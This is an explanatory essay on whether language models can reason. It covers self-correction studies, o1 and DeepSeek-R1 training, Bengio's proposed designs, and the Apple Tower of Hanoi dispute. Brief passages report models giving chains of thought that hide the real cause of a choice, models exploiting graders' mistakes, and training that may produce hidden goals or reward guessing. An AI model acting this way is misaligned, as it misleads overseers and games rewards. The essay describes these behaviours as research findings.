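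Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but in some of them the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could therefore fix some of its mistakes when it was told which answers were wrong. Without that information, it often failed to identify its mistakes and sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones.

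The wording of the request may explain part of the drop, because a model asked to find problems may report some that aren't there. With a gentler request to verify its answer, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, lost only half a percentage point on GSM8K. The evidence that reviewing didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Debate between copies of a model was also a poor use of computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that wrote nine answers between them scored 83.0%, while a simple vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

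This is compatible with Tree of Thoughts, in which GPT-4 usefully judged its own partial solutions. Whether 8 and 10 can make 24 is a small question, and GPT-4 can answer it without knowing how it reached those numbers. But if it has misread a word problem, it will probably misread it again when it reviews its answer. Researchers have continued to disagree about self-correction. The title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) directly contradicts Huang and colleagues, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in this ability.

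Checking a chain of thought also means asking whether it shows what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that written reasoning can leave out what drove a model's choice. For example, a model might choose option A because the earlier answers in the prompt were all A, then give a sensible argument for A that never mentions the pattern.

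This matters less in maths, where a proof is valid whatever led the model to write it. It matters a great deal when a model recommends one job applicant over another and its stated reasons aren't the real ones, because a grader could approve every line and miss the bias. It also makes a thoughtful-looking chain weaker evidence of deliberate thinking. Still, the experiments with dots and late steps show that the answers to word problems did depend on the chain.

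### Drawing out an ability or adding one

A five-word instruction can't teach a model arithmetic, so when one makes a model much better at word problems, the model must already have had most of the ability needed to solve them. Wei and colleagues concluded that the usual way of testing models gives only a "lower bound" on what they can do, though they left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Voting only counts the answers a model has already produced. Hinton could cite both results as signs that language models already reasoned and that the standard tests had understated this ability.

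Checking looks more like something researchers had to add. To judge its own answers well, GPT-4 needed hundreds of thousands of human labels, or a program that prompted it with small questions at the right moments; simply asking it to judge them wasn't enough. In Tree of Thoughts, that program also kept track of the alternatives and, in the crosswords, went back when one of them failed. Yao and colleagues describe their method as adding a "System 2" to the model's "System 1", much as Bengio would. He could also point out that the step grader, like the separate world model he wanted, evaluates another network's solutions.

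Hinton could reasonably have replied that if old methods and more training were enough, researchers already had the ingredients. The grader was GPT-4 with further training, not a new kind of network, and Yao and colleagues trace their search back to work by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw in the 1950s. But Bengio had also thought that small changes might be enough, so the success of these methods fitted both his forecast and Hinton's view.

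Either man could also have cited the speed of progress. At the start of 2022, the best score on GSM8K was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with a trained grader. By August 2023, GPT-4 scored about 95%. Some of the gain came from a better model, and some may have come from training on the test questions, which had been public since 2021. Even so, progress was fast enough to make a forecast of a few years plausible for school mathematics.

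Search and checking were less certain to help with unfamiliar problems. They can only choose among the steps a model proposes, so the model had to learn to propose better ones. Even an exact checker had hardly helped GPT-4 with block-stacking problems that used misleading names.

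## Models trained to think before answering

From 2024, developers taught models to propose better steps by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. They called these models "reasoning models".

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, about fourteen months after Bengio told the Senate that a breakthrough might be close. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of thought before answering. It reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. GPT-4 had seldom corrected itself unprompted. OpenAI didn't disclose which problems it used, how it graded the attempts or how large the model was. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought.

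| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American school students | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH, the collection used to test step graders in 2023 | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 89th percentile |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's general model at the time. The announcement gives its AIME score as 12% in the main text and 9.3% in the appendix. On GPQA Diamond, o1 beat experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison, though OpenAI warned that this didn't mean it was more capable than someone with a PhD in every respect.

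The older methods still helped. A single answer from o1 to an AIME problem was wrong about a quarter of the time, but its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a trained grader ranked 1,000. Accuracy also rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but OpenAI's charts show computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required several times as much computing power.

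o1 also did better on trick questions. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that it knew 20 pairs of six-sided dice can't add up to 250 (the most that 40 dice can show is 240). The writer found it surprisingly hard to invent puzzles that o1 couldn't solve, though a few still defeated it. The gains were uneven. People who compared answers strongly preferred the early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some ordinary language tasks.

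### Sixteen answers and a reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek explained much more about its own reasoning model, which it released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had learned only to predict text. They first trained a version called R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the training went like this:

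1. The model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning first.
2. A program checks the final answers. For mathematics it compares them with the known result, and for programming it runs the code on test cases.
3. The training program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the other 15.
4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in the better answers become more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

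As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. The comparison within the group uses

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it.

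Suppose the model is asked to solve 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7). Four of the 16 answers correctly give *x* = 14, and the other twelve give *x* = 7 because the model didn't double the 7. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

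R1-Zero also received a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. When all 16 answers follow the format, this reward adds the same amount to each answer's total and cancels out. Two other terms in the training formula limit how much a single update can change the model and how far the model can drift from a recent copy of itself.

Guo and colleagues did not grade the individual steps, although OpenAI had found step grading very effective in 2023. A chain with a wrong step still received the full reward if its final answer happened to be correct. They avoided trained graders for reasoning problems because they had seen models learn to exploit the graders' mistakes. An exact check of the final answer gives less information but is much harder to exploit. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning worked so much better here than in Hu and colleagues' experiments,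 where a language model supplied the reward.

The training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among its answers raised it to 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The model increasingly went back over its work, and at one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, so the word is weak evidence by itself, and the scores are better evidence that some of the checking worked.

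R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the released model, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. At first, the readable examples hurt performance, and an intermediate version scored only 59.0% on AIME, but R1 reached 79.8%.

### Bengio's verdicts from 2024 to 2026

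Shortly before o1 came out, Bengio was still unsure what chatbots were missing. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he agreed that they didn't reason or plan as well as people and that closing the gap might take new breakthroughs. But he pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, already planned better than people within its narrow field. In his view, the breakthrough would have to combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with AlphaGo's planning.

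In *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* (July 2024), Bengio and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked whether some human thought is deliberate in a way that nothing like the models of the time could match, or whether "it is just a matter of scale, some richer data" and fairly simple improvements. They answered that they didn't know, and noted that early models had given foolish answers to common-sense questions that larger ones handled well a year later. Their answer was more cautious than Bengio's 2023 testimony, in which he said some ingredients were definitely missing.

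o1 impressed him. In October 2024, Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, wrote that researchers had long considered the lack of internal deliberation one of AI's main weaknesses. A new form of AI with such deliberation suggested "we might potentially be on the brink" of closing the gap to human-level reasoning. He linked to OpenAI's announcement and cited a jump from 35.5% to 97.8% on simple Blocksworld problems.

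Bengio's phrase "might potentially" is heavily hedged, and he still had some reservations the next year. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI* reports a keynote in which he said models still struggled with abstract reasoning and planning. *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), his slides for a European financial-stability conference that September, lists the main gaps that remained before human-level AI. For reasoning, he wrote "still some incoherences, outstanding progress over past year". He rated AI's planning as worse than people's but improving exponentially, with the length of task that AI could handle doubling every seven months.

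By his own later judgement, Bengio was therefore right that someone might soon supply deliberate reasoning. He was also right to expect, in June 2023, that developers would keep the existing kind of network and change what they trained it to do, which is close to what R1's developers did. But other researchers found the method, and it left out much of what he had thought necessary.

### The route Bengio proposed

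*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), published a month after R1, still proposed separating a world model from an inference machine. In this design, called Scientist AI, the world model would generate theories that explain the data, and the inference machine would answer questions by weighing all the plausible theories. Bengio and his colleagues wrote that ordinary language models lack this separation because developers train them directly to produce text.

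The weight of a theory depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write the theory down halves its prior weight. To estimate whether an action would do harm, the system would use

P(harm | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory),

with the sum over all the theories. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and the second takes two more bits to state. The first then gets a weight of 80% and the second 20%. If the first puts the chance of harm at 5% and the second puts it at 90%, the answer is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90%, or 22%. A system that committed itself to the better theory would answer 5% and might go ahead.

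Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages this kind of overconfidence because it doesn't penalize a network for assigning all the probability to one of several equally good explanations. Standard reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, which Bengio's GFlowNets should avoid. DeepSeek's training didn't address this weakness and only had to make correct answers more frequent.

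R1 had more in common with his plan than this suggests. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the value of a separate world model with AlphaGo, which became superhuman because the exact rules of Go let it generate and learn from games that nobody had played. R1 learned in a similar way, by generating its own solutions and comparing them with an exact standard. Its answer checker played a role like that of the rules of Go, but DeepSeek had to supply it, it worked only during training, and it checked only the final answer. A separate world model of medicine would have to be learned from data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods have generally done worse where the world model must be learned, and that nobody had yet tried their proposed training methods at the scale of the leading models.

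Their other argument for separation is that people write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less text, so current methods "may be missing something fundamental". That inference is reasonable for learning but weaker for reasoning, because a model that needs an enormous amount of text to learn a skill may still use it well afterwards.

### Bengio's 2026 design

By 2026 Bengio's main complaint about reasoning models was that people couldn't trust them. In an interview recorded that April, he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that companies should train AI to estimate what is true, not to imitate or please people. He thought developers could keep most of their techniques and data, and mainly change the training objective and the format of the data.

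Bengio's group set out the theory in July in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Their method first converts ordinary text into records of who claimed what. A drug company's statement that its pill is safe would be recorded as the company's claim, leaving open whether the pill is safe. A network called the Predictor then learns to give the probability that a statement is true. It can answer immediately, which the researchers compare to System 1. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes relevant intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor assesses whether these are true and averages over them, which the researchers compare to System 2.

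This resembles a chain of thought, except that the system has to assign a probability to each statement. R1's training did not reward it for estimating these probabilities. The design also allows no reward that depends on what happens after the system releases an answer. In R1's last training stage, by contrast, some rewards came from a model that predicted which answers people would prefer, and Bengio and colleagues think such training can produce hidden goals. They specify what the conversion of text must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

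Wiblin doubted Bengio's suggestion that the new design might also be more capable, because companies would presumably be investing more in it if it were. Bengio replied that they were too busy competing through small changes to their current methods, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that the design would reason better. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. His case for the design in 2026 therefore rests on safety. By then, the success of reasoning models had made it much harder to argue that AI couldn't reason well without a separate world model.

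### The towers that models couldn't move

The best-known challenge to reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models might have seen the questions in training. They instead used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

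To move *n* disks, one moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If T(*n*) is the number of moves, then

T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The method stays the same, but the solver has to follow it for longer as disks are added.

Shojaee and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models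 hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says an AI model, Claude Opus, mostly wrote. His best point concerns a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple researchers counted every failure on those versions against the models, so those results have to be thrown out.

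Lawsen's argument about length is weaker. He estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 12 disks. But he admits that most models failed before nine disks, whose 511 moves would need only about 5,000 tokens. He thinks the models chose to stop early. In another user's replication, one model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some of the failures, and it fits the shorter chains of thought. Length doesn't explain the failures well on another of Apple's puzzles, in which red and blue checkers swap places. With *n* checkers of each colour, it takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so even ten of each need only 120.

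Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a firm result. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard exercise for programming students, so a model could recall the program without working anything out. Still, the test suggests that the models knew the method and had trouble carrying it out. That would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help.

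Whether the reasoning models of early 2025 lost track of the moves or stopped before finishing, they were unreliable at long tasks with simple rules. Apple's larger claim, that these failures reveal a fundamental limit, has held up poorly. Later in 2025, Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5 without tools, and one of the valid plans it wrote was longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Models still failed when tasks were long enough, but they could handle much longer ones than before.

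### New abilities or steadier old ones

A second dispute is over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways of reasoning or only makes it use abilities it already had more often. According to Shojaee and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued for the latter in 2025. They compared models with and without the extra training on pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. As *k* grew, the two kinds of model reached the same level.

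If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A model that solves it on 80% of attempts is sixteen times as likely to succeed on the first try, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 is only slightly higher, at practically 100%. If that's the general pattern, the training has made rare successes common.

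DeepSeek's account largely supports Yue and colleagues. Guo and colleagues write that the base model already had "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning brought out. The base model had read a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for the training to select. The reward formula also supports them, because a group of 16 wrong answers gives the model nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, 85% of its groups will contain no correct answer. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a critical difficulty for hard questions, and notes that one popular method drops the questions on which every attempt failed.

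One good reply is that when *k* is large, pass@*k* may count a weak model's lucky guesses as ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of hitting the right one.

The other reply is that steadier performance on small steps becomes a new ability on long problems. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about 0.2% of the time, and only about 4% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 70% per step, it will solve the five-step problem 17% of the time, and 95% of its groups will contain a success to learn from. No single step is new, but the model can now learn to reliably solve a problem it almost never solved before, and the training can then move on to longer ones.

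Shojaee and colleagues' own measurements fit this better than either extreme. They gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens, so the models without extended thinking could make more attempts. The two kinds performed about equally on 500 problems from MATH, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The reasoning models led on AIME 2024 and by more on AIME 2025. They also led on puzzles of medium difficulty, despite the other models' extra attempts. The AIME results are hard to interpret because people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one while models scored lower, which suggests that some 2024 questions had leaked into the training text. The puzzle results are less likely to be affected by such leaks.

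Hinton's supporters can cite Yue and colleagues, since an ability that training merely brings out must already have been in the model. Bengio's supporters can reply that he had complained about the lack of *reliable* reasoning, and that a model doesn't reason reliably if it needs 64 attempts and someone else to pick out the right one.

### Where a program can check the answer

Guo and colleagues expected that machines trained by reinforcement learning would surpass people at any task that a program can reliably check, and that progress would be slower where nobody can write a good reward. Mathematics suits this method best because computers can check a formal proof line by line. Plans are also easy to check, and by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly outscored the best conventional planning program in Corrêa and colleagues' tests on problems written with ordinary names.

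Checking also has to be quick. Tests can show whether a change to a large software project works, but they take a long time to run. DeepSeek therefore did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 wasn't hugely better than DeepSeek-V3 at it. For writing, which no program can grade reliably, DeepSeek relied on examples from human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. It is much harder to assign a reward of 1 or 0 based on whether a research question is worth asking or an experiment is persuasive.

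The scores of o1 and its successors are strong evidence against LeCun's remark of January 2024 that language models "can't really reason", unless reasoning means a particular kind of process rather than success at problems that require it. They aren't evidence against his complaint that AI lacks a cat's understanding of the physical world. Someone could accept that a model reasons well about algebra and still agree with LeCun that loading a dishwasher will require another kind of system.

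### World models and honest uncertainty

Performance had therefore risen a great deal since 2023, and so had reliability where answers are easy to check. It's less clear that reasoning models had acquired the other abilities Bengio counted under System 2.

Bengio had wanted a world model that is compact, represents causes, and is separate from the part that answers questions. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek reported building one for o1 or R1. A network might still form a good world model without a separate part for it. Gemini's success with disguised planning problems is indirect evidence for this, since it is hard to complete a long plan without tracking how each move changes the situation. But the studies of taxi routes and orbits found that excellent predictions can come from a poor world model, so a high score doesn't rule one out. To check, outsiders would have to look inside the network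 or test it after changing the rules halfway through a problem.

The evidence for calibrated uncertainty is weaker still. A calibrated system is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. R1's main reward did not encourage this. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so the training favours guessing. R1 solved nearly 80% of the AIME problems but correctly answered only 30% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Long deliberation can't recover a fact that the model never learned, and a reliable system would need to detect when it lacks one.

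A different reward would encourage honesty. Suppose a model outputs the probability that a statement is true, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it's false. If the statement has a 60% chance of being true, an output of 100% has an average penalty of 0.4, while an output of 60% has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, the lowest possible. Bengio's Predictor relies on an objective of this kind, whose best solution is the honest probability. Companies may have added something similar to their training without saying so. But in April 2026, nearly three years after he listed uncertainty among the missing pieces, Bengio was still asking them to replace their objective.
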